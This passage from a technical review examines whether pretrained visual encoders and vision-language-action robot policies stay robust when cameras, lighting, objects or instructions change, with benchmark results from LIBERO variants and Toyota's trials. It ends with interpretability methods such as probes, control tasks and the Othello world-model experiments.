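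When a combination included a new table surface, the policy could partly succeed by ignoring that change. Combinations of new heights and positions required a grasp that no demonstration contained, and better features cannot supply a movement the policy has never learned. Even the policy with earlier robot data succeeded only 2 times out of 9.

### Mild and severe shifts

A frozen encoder might also cause problems for agents that learn a world model, because the model must predict and reconstruct what the agent sees using features learned for another purpose. The only previous study of such agents found that pretrained encoders made them no faster to train and slightly worse under distribution shift. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that its tests were too mild, since the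 agents had already seen the same type of changes during training.

They used DreamerV3, the agent Keller and colleagues used to compare curiosity methods, and replaced its small visual network with a pretrained encoder, either DINOv2 (a larger successor to DINO) or CLIP (which was trained to match images with their captions). They froze the encoder, fine-tuned the last quarter of its layers, or fine-tuned all of it. For comparison, they trained DreamerV3's usual visual network from scratch.

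In one task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist picked up household objects. The mild shift used unfamiliar objects placed slightly further out than in training. The severe shift also changed the table, which had looked the same throughout training, to a darker wooden one. In the other task, a car trained in clear daylight had to drive in fog, rain or darkness. The score is 0 for random play and 1 for the maximum possible return, so a fall of 100% means the agent does no better than random.

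Under the mild shift, the network trained from scratch was still the best, as in the earlier study, and scores fell by only 4.7% on average across all agents. On the dark table, the score of the agent trained from scratch fell by 106%, so it did worse than random play, while the score of the agent with partly fine-tuned DINOv2 fell by 28%. In the driving task, the agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its score in the less severe bad weather and 87% in the severe weather, while the one with frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%.

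These are the clearest gains from pretraining in any of the encoder studies, and they came under kinds of change that the agent had not seen in training. But they are based on only three training runs per agent and one or two shifts per task. DINOv2 also has about four times as many parameters as the network trained from scratch, so size may explain some of the difference. Pretraining did not speed up learning, even with fine-tuning.

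### How fine-tuning damages an encoder

The fully fine-tuned encoders had the same pretraining as the others but lost most of its benefit under the most severe shifts. On the dark table, agents using them did worse than random play, and the robot tended to turn its camera away from the table. In the driving task, the agents handled the milder bad weather, but their performance collapsed in severe conditions.

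Fine-tuning changes an encoder's weights to improve results on the training situations, and it can lose features that those situations do not require. Suppose a pretrained encoder outputs the cube's position x, whatever the tablecloth. Let t be 0 for the training tablecloth and 1 for another one. An encoder that outputs x + 3t gives the same results throughout training, so fine-tuning can turn the first encoder into the second. On the new tablecloth, the output is wrong by 3. The change may even improve training results if the training tablecloth has a pattern that helps to locate the cube.

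Jones and colleagues found signs of both processes. They tested whether the encoders could still recognise ordinary photographs by giving each photograph the most common label among the five most similar to it. Accuracy dropped with partial fine-tuning and became very poor with full fine-tuning, a loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a two-dimensional map of the agent's internal states, images of the old and new tables overlapped when the encoder was frozen and moved apart as fine-tuning increased. The parts of the agent that choose actions then received inputs unlike any from training. The fully fine-tuned CLIP also directed more of its attention to the table.

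Leaving the encoder frozen can also hurt performance. Frozen CLIP did badly at driving even in good weather, probably because its features represent the image as a whole and keep little detail about where things are. Partial fine-tuning was the best compromise, with the highest average score under the most severe shift in three of the four combinations of task and encoder. In the fourth, driving with DINOv2, the frozen encoder scored highest.

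*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of freezing more directly, in familiar conditions. Its small robot policy, built on DINOv2, succeeded in 97.0% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Freezing the encoder lowered the success rate by 19.8 points, to about 77%. With an encoder of the same design that started from random weights and was trained along with the policy, the rate was 78.1%. Pretraining therefore helped a lot when the encoder was trained further, but frozen pretrained features did no better than features learned from the demonstrations alone.

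LIBERO's tests resemble its demonstrations, so this experiment does not show how well the fully fine-tuned encoder would perform under a distribution shift. Chen and colleagues tested their policy on a two-armed robot with varied backgrounds and lighting, and its success rate fell only from 75.8% to 73.4%. But 25,000 of its 27,500 training demonstrations already contained such variations, so the small drop could reflect either robust features or just training on enough examples.

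The same study found that limiting the information that reaches a policy can help or harm it. Cutting each camera view from 256 pieces of visual information to 48 raised the success rate from 83.2% to 97.0%. But an information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information instead of capping the number of pieces, lowered success from 95.8% to 33.0% on tasks where the instruction determines the goal. According to Chen and colleagues, it suppressed the information that the instruction should have picked out. A bottleneck helped GenDa's walking robots ignore their location, but there the designers knew which information the policy could do without.

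### Newer measurements

Both the proxy for the robot finger and the Jaccard index concern a few things in a scene. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, test whether an encoder captures everything the simulator knows. For each object, simple linear layers have to predict its position, rotation, size and material from the encoder's output. Other layers predict the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the position of its gripper. An encoder m gets the score

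S(m) = average over all quantities of (m's result − worst result) / (best result − worst result),

where the best and worst results are those of the encoders in the comparison. If three encoders predict an object's material with 60%, 70% and 90% accuracy, they get 0, 0.33 and 1 for that quantity.

Dong and colleagues compared nine encoders in three simulators, one of which has a substantial shift between training and testing. They report that this score correlated strongly with policy success, more strongly than segmentation and other earlier measures did. They also checked the result on two tasks with a real robot arm. Unlike Träuble and colleagues' proxy, the score does not require a deliberate shift between the images used to fit the layers and those used to test them.

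Because the score is relative, adding a very bad encoder to the comparison can change the scores of all the others and even their order. An encoder also scores higher for preserving information about the lighting, which a policy for picking up cubes would do better to ignore. For the robot finger, the cube's position and rotation accounted for most of the predictive power, and a plain average over all quantities would dilute their contribution.

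*Ego Guidance* (2026) trains robot policies to predict a representation of a future camera image as well as choose actions. It compares six encoders as the source of that representation, using a version of LIBERO with seven kinds of shift. The encoder built to reconstruct images did worst, with a success rate of 60.0%. The others, such as DINOv2, do not have to preserve every detail of an image. Different encoders also helped with different shifts, so an average over all seven can hide an encoder's weak points. The encoders supplied a training target rather than the policy's input, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about frozen encoders. Still, it agrees with the robot finger experiment, where a low reconstruction error did not show how well the encoder would handle colours it had not seen.

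### Choosing a measurement

Jones and colleagues also tested which measurements predicted their agents' scores under the most severe shifts. In the two tasks, the scores had correlations of 0.80 and 0.81 with the Jaccard index, and 0.92 and 0.86 with accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Burns and colleagues had found ImageNet accuracy to be a poor predictor. The difference is probably due to fine-tuning. Accuracy on photographs measures how good the original pretraining was at classification when all the encoders are frozen, but mostly measures how much of that pretraining has been lost when they are fine-tuned to different degrees.

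Even so, neither measurement is reliable for deciding how much to fine-tune. Both were lower for partly fine-tuned encoders than for frozen ones, although robustness was usually higher. The correlations also come from only a few encoder versions per task. Performance in the training environment was again a bad guide, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.50.

The table lists what someone choosing an encoder would need for each measurement, along with the results so far.

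| Measurement | What it needs | What it predicted | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in training conditions | A trained policy for every encoder | Reward on cube colours new only to the policy | Colours new to the encoder; severe shifts in the model-based study |
| Reconstruction error | Unlabelled images | Reward on colours new only to the policy; weakly, success on the real finger | New colours for the encoder in simulation |
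| Predicting factors in familiar conditions | Images with known object positions | Training reward; reward on colours new only to the policy | Colours new to the encoder |
| Predicting factors under the shift | Labelled images from similar changed conditions | Reward on colours new to the encoder; success on the real finger | Added nothing for regularised policies on colours new only to the policy |
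| Disentanglement | Images with all factors labelled | A slight advantage on colours new only to the policy | No effect at equal informativeness |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | Labelled photographs | Robustness among encoders fine-tuned to different degrees | Frozen vision transformers |
| Shape bias | Photographs with conflicting shape and texture | Robustness among three ResNets | Vision transformers |
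| Jaccard index | Photographs with outlined objects; a network with attention weights | Robustness of frozen vision transformers | Fell under partial fine-tuning while robustness usually rose; does not apply to ResNets |
| Predicting the full simulator state | A simulator and the location of each object in the image | Policy success in three simulators and on two real tasks | Scores depend on which encoders are in the comparison |

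## Robot policies pretrained on demonstrations and web data

A frozen image encoder gives a policy information about what is in view, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) is also meant to connect words to movements. It starts from a network pretrained on both images and text, so it has probably been trained on examples of forks, mugs and stoves in millions of contexts before it controls a robot. If pretraining produces concepts that still work when the scene changes, robot researchers would most expect to find them in VLAs.

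### How a VLA works

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2026) describes the usual way to train these policies. Developers start with a vision-language model (VLM), a network with billions of parameters pretrained on web images and text. They train it further on large collections of robot demonstrations, then fine-tune it on a few demonstrations of the tasks they want it to perform, recorded with their own robot and cameras.

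The VLM turns the camera images and the instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers. An action component turns these tokens into movements. In some VLAs it predicts movements one piece at a time, much as a language model predicts words. In others it is a separate network, the action expert, which reads the VLM's tokens and the robot's joint positions and outputs a series of upcoming movements. Training is mostly behaviour cloning, with no task reward. A simple version minimises

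(1/K) × Σ |predicted movement − demonstrated movement|, summed over the next K movements.

If the person moved the gripper 2 cm to the right and the network predicts 1.5 cm, the error is 0.5 cm. The error doesn't depend on why the network predicted that movement, so a network that recognises the fork can have the same error as one that has memorised where the fork always lay.

A policy could get general concepts from the VLM, which can supply the identity of objects and the meaning of words, and from the robot demonstrations, which can supply knowledge of grasping and pushing. Fine-tuning may overwrite these concepts, as it did in the encoders that Jones and colleagues tested, or the action component may learn to do without them. Robot data encourage the second problem, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via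 Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Each source covers few conditions, so the same task keeps appearing with the same background and viewpoint, and the policy can use these as cues.

### Seven changes to a familiar benchmark

The most widely used test for VLAs is LIBERO, which has 40 tasks in its four main suites. A LIBERO score is close to a training score because, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO*, the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, scenery and goals as the training tasks, with only very slight differences in the objects' positions.

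*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models. The table shows success rates for four of the models. OpenVLA is an early open VLA, OpenVLA-OFT is a version with improved fine-tuning, and π0 is from the company Physical Intelligence.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
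| Nothing | 76.5% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% |
| Camera position or angle | 0.8% | 13.8% | 10.4% | 56.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 3.5% | 6.0% | 38.7% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 58.8% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 88.7% |
| Background textures | 34.8% | 81.4% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Image noise and blur | 15.2% | 79.0% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 74.2% |

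Models that succeed about 95% of the time on the original tasks can succeed less than 30% of the time when the camera or the starting pose changes. Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, which is true of some, such as turning the camera by 2 degrees, but others double its distance from the scene.

The models handle new lighting and backgrounds much better, partly because of the wrist camera. Three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials when only the outside camera was blacked out, but success fell almost to zero when both cameras were. The wrist camera's close view of the gripper and object changes little when the surroundings change, so some of this robustness comes from the camera's position rather than from what the network learned.

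The layout results also combine two kinds of change. Adding unfamiliar objects hardly affected several models, including π0, but moving the target object caused large drops in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where targets usually are.

### Following an instruction or ignoring it

Rewording the instruction reduced performance less on average than most other changes. The models may understand paraphrases, but rewording would also have no effect on a policy that ignores the instruction. Suppose a scene contains alphabet soup and tomato sauce, and every demonstration recorded there picks up the soup. A policy that always picks up the soup will do equally well with "pick up the alphabet soup" and "could you get me the soup, please". The experimenter has to ask for the sauce to find out whether the policy uses the instruction.

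Fei and colleagues first gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success hardly changed on LIBERO's object suite and fell substantially only on the suite of long tasks. They then changed both the instruction and the goal to another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. This resembles the goal misgeneralisation seen in CoinRun.

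Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the models ignore instructions is too strong. π0 lost 35 points when the instructions were reworded, which would not happen if it ignored the text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *LIBERO-MOR* that adding one irrelevant clause to an instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5% of its normal level. The text clearly affects this model's movements, even though the model often fails to follow the instruction.

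Training data probably explain part of this. If each scene comes with only one task, the image already determines the movement and the instruction adds no information. When Tsagkas and colleagues trained policies on two tasks with both objects in view, so that only the instruction distinguished the tasks, the policies went to the named object.

### When objects move

LIBERO-PRO modifies the LIBERO benchmark by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, with 50 trials per task. π0 and π0.5 score above 90% on standard LIBERO, but success nearly collapsed for all three models when objects moved or the task changed slightly, even though the new tasks were built from parts of the training tasks. On the suite of varied goals, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials with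 moved objects, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. The researchers suggest that π0.5 did better because it is larger and had more varied training data, but the comparison doesn't isolate either factor.

The individual failures look like replayed movements. A robot told to pick up salad dressing grasped a can of soup that researchers had put where the bottle had been. When they removed the bottle and left its spot empty, the robot closed its gripper on air. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" produced nearly the same movement. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on failed when asked to do one after the other. These examples illustrate the failures but don't show how often each occurred.

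OpenVLA-OFT scores 74% under layout changes in LIBERO-Plus, while scores in LIBERO-PRO are near zero. These results are hard to compare directly because the tests involve different models and LIBERO-Plus averages over added objects as well as moved ones. The score also depends on how far the experimenter moves the object. Performance drops in both benchmarks, but neither gives a single figure for how robust VLAs are.

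Several conditions usually change at once outside a simulator, so Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each combination. Let s be OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with no change, a and b its rates with each change alone, and c its rate with both. Their measure of interaction simplifies to

(s·c − a·b) / (s + a + b + c)².

If s is 0.9, a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the measure is zero when c = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 33%. If the policy succeeds only 20% of the time with both changes, the measure is −0.025. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, so success rates under single changes overstate success under combined ones.

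### The Toyota trials

These benchmarks compare a pretrained policy's performance before and after a change. Testing whether pretraining helped requires comparing the policy with a similar one without that pretraining. The Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team made this comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model is a single policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks that the institute recorded itself.

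The policy uses CLIP to encode images and instructions but doesn't contain a full VLM. The single-task policies it was compared with have the same design and apparently the same CLIP encoders. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of pretraining on robot demonstrations and provides little evidence about the benefit of web data.

The team measured performance with unusual care. The people running the real robots did not know which policy they were testing, and a computer randomised the order. They recreated each starting scene by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. Each real task had 50 trials per policy and condition, and each simulated task usually had 200. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the measured success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points over 50 trials and 16 over 10, so noise can easily look like progress in a small study. The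 team warns that this may be happening in many robotics papers.

The table shows in how many comparisons the pretrained and fine-tuned policy was better than the single-task policy by a statistically significant margin.

| Tasks | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| In the pretraining data, real | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and short, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
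| New and long, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New and long, real | 2 of 5 | Not tested |

On the 16 familiar simulated tasks, the pretrained policy's advantage is much wider under changed lighting, camera positions, colours and textures. On the five long tasks under shift, it won only one, but both policies succeeded so rarely that a difference was hard to detect. Measured by the share of steps completed, it won four. The pretrained policy also needed less data. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, it beat the single-task policy after fine-tuning on only 15% of the demonstrations.

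Fine-tuning occasionally hurt performance. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy never moved the robot from its starting pose in 89 of 200 trials, and did much worse than both the single-task policy and the pretrained policy without fine-tuning.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation and with new objects in the real world. It did worse in ordinary real-world conditions and at an unfamiliar robot station. The team suspects the policy was hard to steer with instructions because its language encoder was small.

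An error in preparing the data may also have contributed. Before training, the team rescaled each measurement x to

y = 2(x − low) / (high − low) − 1,

where "low" and "high" are the 2nd and 98th percentiles for that source of data, and then limited y to between −1.5 and 1.5. Because of a bug, some pretraining examples used the percentiles of a different source. A 5 cm movement becomes 0 if the range is 0 to 10 cm, but −0.5 if it is 0 to 20 cm, so the same movement could reach the network as different numbers. The team found the bug after the main trials and repeated only a smaller experiment in simulation. Correcting it made little difference in usual conditions and improved results under shift. The published figures therefore probably understate the benefit of pretraining, by an unknown amount in the real world.

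The team did not repeat the training runs, so it can't tell how much the results depend on chance in training. It also chose the real-world changes after informal tests, leaving out those that would make most trials fail. This makes differences between policies easier to see, but it excludes the kind of shift under which VLAs collapsed in LIBERO-PRO.

A pretrained policy can be far more robust than a single-task policy and still be unreliable. Suppose that moving the camera cuts the single-task policy's success rate from 80% to 10% and the pretrained policy's from 90% to 30%. The Toyota study would report that pretraining tripled success under shift, and LIBERO-Plus would report a loss of 60 points. Both would be correct, but the pretrained policy would still fail 70% of the time after the camera moved.

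### Separating the object from the skill

Tsagkas and colleagues looked for where a VLA stops using what its VLM has learned. They trained policies on a real robot arm with two skill-object pairs, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back, using 16 demonstrations per pair. Then they swapped the objects and instructed the policies, for example, to rotate the banana. They ran this test in four scenarios. Each trial earned one point for going to the right object, one for performing the right skill and one for completing the task.

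| Policy | Trained pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OTTER | 93.8% | 30.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 38.2% |
| w²VLA | 95.1% | 91.7% |

A policy that always picks the right object but repeats the skill it learned with that object scores one point out of three, or 33%. OTTER and π0.5 did roughly this. Both kept the VLM frozen, so fine-tuning cannot have damaged its concepts. The policies could tell a banana from a carrot, but the action component had learned "banana" and "move back" as a unit.

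Their fix, w²VLA, separates information about the object from information about the skill. A frozen VLM compares the object's name with each patch of the image to produce a heatmap of where the object is. The heatmap adjusts the network's internal description of the robot's state, and then the skill's name adjusts it. During training, the researchers hid the other visual features half the time so that the policy could not infer the skill from the object's appearance. In one scenario, the full method scored 94.4% on swapped pairs, compared with 58.3% without hiding those features and 55.6% when the skill was applied before the object.

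This is good evidence that a VLM's concepts can transfer to new actions if the design forces the policy to use them. The experiment is small, with six trials per combination, and the robot receives the skill and the object as separate inputs. Another VLM has to break complicated requests into steps of this form. Performance fell by only 8.3 points when both objects were replaced with unfamiliar ones in the scenario tested, but the policy had trouble when a new shape required a different movement.

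### Removing visual shortcuts

To study shortcuts based on the camera view, Kim and colleagues trained policies on one group of LIBERO tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the views. An ordinary VLA never completed the task it was given, and in 73% of trials it performed a task from the group it had seen from that view in training.

Their method, DILL, begins with two video encoders. One learns to give matching codes to the same clip when its viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality changes, and so captures the task. The other learns to give matching codes to different clips that share those conditions. For each clip, training minimises

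−ln [ e^(match/τ) / Σ e^(similarity/τ) ],

where "match" is the similarity between the clip's code and the code it should resemble, the sum covers all the codes in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. With τ = 0.1, a match of 0.9 and two other similarities of 0.4, the loss is about 0.01. If all three are 0.4, it is 1.1. A further penalty discourages the two encoders from capturing the same information.

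The policy then learns to predict the task code of the next few frames and uses this prediction to choose its movements. A penalty also keeps its description of the current scene separate from the viewing conditions. With swapped views, DILL completed 58% of the tasks and took the shortcut in 5% of trials. Giving an ordinary VLA the same altered videos raised its success rate to only 2%. Predicting future codes from a standard video encoder left the success rate at 0%, because those codes still contained information about the view.

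On a real robot with swapped views, DILL raised success from 29.7% to 80.2%. A version that used the current task code instead of the future one reached 83.3%, so removing the shortcut there did not require predicting the future. Predicting the future may have helped a little with other visual changes. Under shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, none of which the encoders had trained on, DILL succeeded in 82.0% of trials, the current-code version in 77.2% and the ordinary VLA in 64.0%.

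### What each repair fixes

A more direct repair is to train the policy on the changes. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of successful attempts under varied conditions. The table compares this repair with the others on LIBERO-Plus and includes π0.5. Tsagkas and colleagues quote the π0.5 scores from another paper.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | Same, varied data | w²VLA | DILL | π0.5 |
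|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | Not reported | 88.6% | 81.6% | 96.9% |
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | 9.8% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| Starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 59.9% | – | 76.6% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 88.6% | – | 86.5% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 87.0% | 69.4% | 96.1% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 87.5% | 70.0% | 95.2% |
| Noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 88.1% | 68.7% | 86.7% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 67.3% | – | 86.0% |

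The columns aren't directly comparable. DILL uses only the outside camera, and its main comparison covers only the four visual changes. It averages 69.1% over those four, against 57.7% for the version of OpenVLA-OFT with the same single camera, but it does worse on lighting and much worse on backgrounds. DILL's encoders had also trained on the same general kinds of visual change. w²VLA received the objects' true locations from the simulator, which makes its task easier.

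Training on varied data almost eliminated failures caused by a new camera viewpoint but barely helped with new starting poses. A new viewpoint changes only what the policy sees, while a new starting pose also requires a different path to the object. w²VLA, in contrast, handles new starting poses better than a moved camera. It learned which movement goes with each place in the image, and moving the camera makes that relation wrong. Rewording the instruction doesn't affect its performance because a separate planner translates every paraphrase into the same command.

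π0.5 has the most even scores, and its 76.6% from new starting poses is far above π0's 6.0%. Large and varied pretraining is a plausible cause, but the two models differ in other ways, and the scores come from different research groups.

### The newest benchmark

Chen and colleagues' LIBERO-MOR adds faults that the earlier benchmarks leave out, such as wrong readings from the robot's joints and delayed commands. It has 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, and seven VLAs each ran 13,200 disturbed trials. Their success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbances to 40–63% with them. π0.5 again did best, though its success rate fell from 97.0% to 62.7%.

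The table shows how much of the undisturbed success rate survived, averaged over the seven models.

| Where the disturbance enters | Success kept |
|---|---|
| Scene (extra objects, changed weight or friction) | 73.8% |
| Commands to the robot | 60.8% |
| Instruction | 56.4% |
| Camera images | 55.4% |
| Robot's own position readings | 54.0% |

Covering part of the image was the most damaging single disturbance, leaving the models with an average of 32.7% of their usual success. The effect of a given disturbance varied greatly between models. Strong motion blur cut π0.5 to 0.5% of its usual success, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every blur strength. With all position readings removed, TBD-VLA fell to 0.5% of its usual success, while π0.5 did about as well as with only a tenth of them missing.

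Mild blur reduces TBD-VLA's success by a third, but strong blur, oddly, reduces it by only about as much. Some of the loss may come from another difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, which Chen and colleagues did not isolate. The comparisons between disturbances are therefore more reliable than the overall size of the drop.

### Narrow fine-tuning and unfamiliar rooms

Simulated benchmarks may understate the benefits of pretraining. Models are fine-tuned on LIBERO's demonstrations before they are tested, and because the camera never moves and each object stays near its usual place, this fine-tuning encourages memorisation. Fei and colleagues showed that the same network can handle new viewpoints when trained on varied data. LIBERO's graphics also make it harder for models to apply concepts learned from the web. Tsagkas and colleagues found that its "cream cheese" is a plain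 blue box, which no model could recognise from photographs of cream cheese. Toyota's simulated trials stopped at a fixed time, which may explain why one task succeeded more often on the real robot.

But many people would also use these models with narrow fine-tuning. A laboratory that records 50 demonstrations from one camera creates the same conditions as LIBERO, and π0.5's failure to rotate a banana happened on a real robot. Skipping fine-tuning is not an easy solution either, because without it Toyota's pretrained policy did no better overall than single-task policies.

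Among these studies, Toyota's came closest to testing policies in an unfamiliar laboratory. It used robot stations that were absent from a task's fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuned policy kept its overall advantage over the single-task policy. However, the stations belonged to the same institute, and the pretrained policy had probably encountered them while learning other tasks. An unfamiliar kitchen would change the camera view, lighting, layout and objects together, and Fei and colleagues' paired tests suggest that performance would drop more than the effects of the individual changes would predict.

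## Evidence from inside trained networks

A robot that reaches for the wrong object may have no concept of the right one, or it may have a concept that its action component does not use. Success rates alone do not distinguish these cases, so some researchers examine the network itself to find out whether a concept is present, used and stable. Much of this work is on language models and networks that predict board game moves, where researchers know which quantities to look for.

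### Probes and control tasks

Even when a probe is accurate, the network may not have computed the quantity itself. The probe might have learned to compute it from cruder information that the network passed along.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this work a probe can do. They probed ELMo, a language model pretrained on text, for each word's part of speech. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is

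accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

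The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but a control is useful only if it allows the same shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

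High accuracy on a control task may not come from the probe alone. The random labels depend only on the word, so a representation that identifies words clearly makes the task easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in that comparison, but a different test had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

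Even a highly selective probe shows only that a network contains information, not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language networks whose training task required a property, such as the tense of a sentence, with networks whose task did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both.

### Removing or changing a variable

To test whether a network uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes it from the representation and measures the effect on the network's main task. In the simplest version, the property lies along a single direction w of length 1, and the researcher replaces the activity x with

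x − (x·w)w.

If x is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), removing the component of x along w leaves (0, 4). This also removes everything else stored along that direction, so a drop in performance might be unrelated to the property.

A suitable control is to remove random directions and see whether this hurts performance just as much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) used this control to compare three removal methods. With an older method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of three cases. This did not happen with the two more precise methods. Giving the missing property back to the network as an explicit input also restored performance better with the more precise methods, which is further evidence that losing the property had caused the drop.

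The best-known example of the stricter test, which sets a variable to a new value, involves a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

### The Othello model

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, similar to a language model, to predict legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, each represented by one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and did not include the board or the rules.

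After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights (about 27%). Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the best layer, against about 26% on the random network. The random network serves as a control, because a probe that worked out the board state by itself should have succeeded on both networks.

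Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the network's internal activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. If the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Suppose these are C3, D6 and E2, and the network's top three predictions are C3, D6 and F5. Missing E2 and including F5 count as two errors. Over 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The part of the network that predicts moves can therefore handle boards that it cannot have been trained on, although each differs by only one square from the board the network had represented.

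Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

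c = m × p.

No weighted sum of m and p equals this product, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from them. When Nanda and colleagues instead trained a linear probe to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", it was right for 99.6% of squares on the best layer. A probe can therefore miss a concept because the researcher's definition doesn't match how the network represents it.

With the right definition, a much simpler intervention worked. Adding a single vector to each layer's activity, in the direction of "mine" or "yours", reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding an "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

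Later studies found representations of the board in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer Othello network, so the result does not require a deep network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of language models on the game and compared their representations directly instead of relying on probes. The paper presents this as more direct evidence that such models learn the board. Networks of different designs formed similar representations, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict, but they all learned the same game.

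### One board or many local rules

The Othello network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the network first represented the whole board correctly with the layer where it first had the right moves. From about halfway through a game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. Interventions on the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then and it no longer needs the full board.

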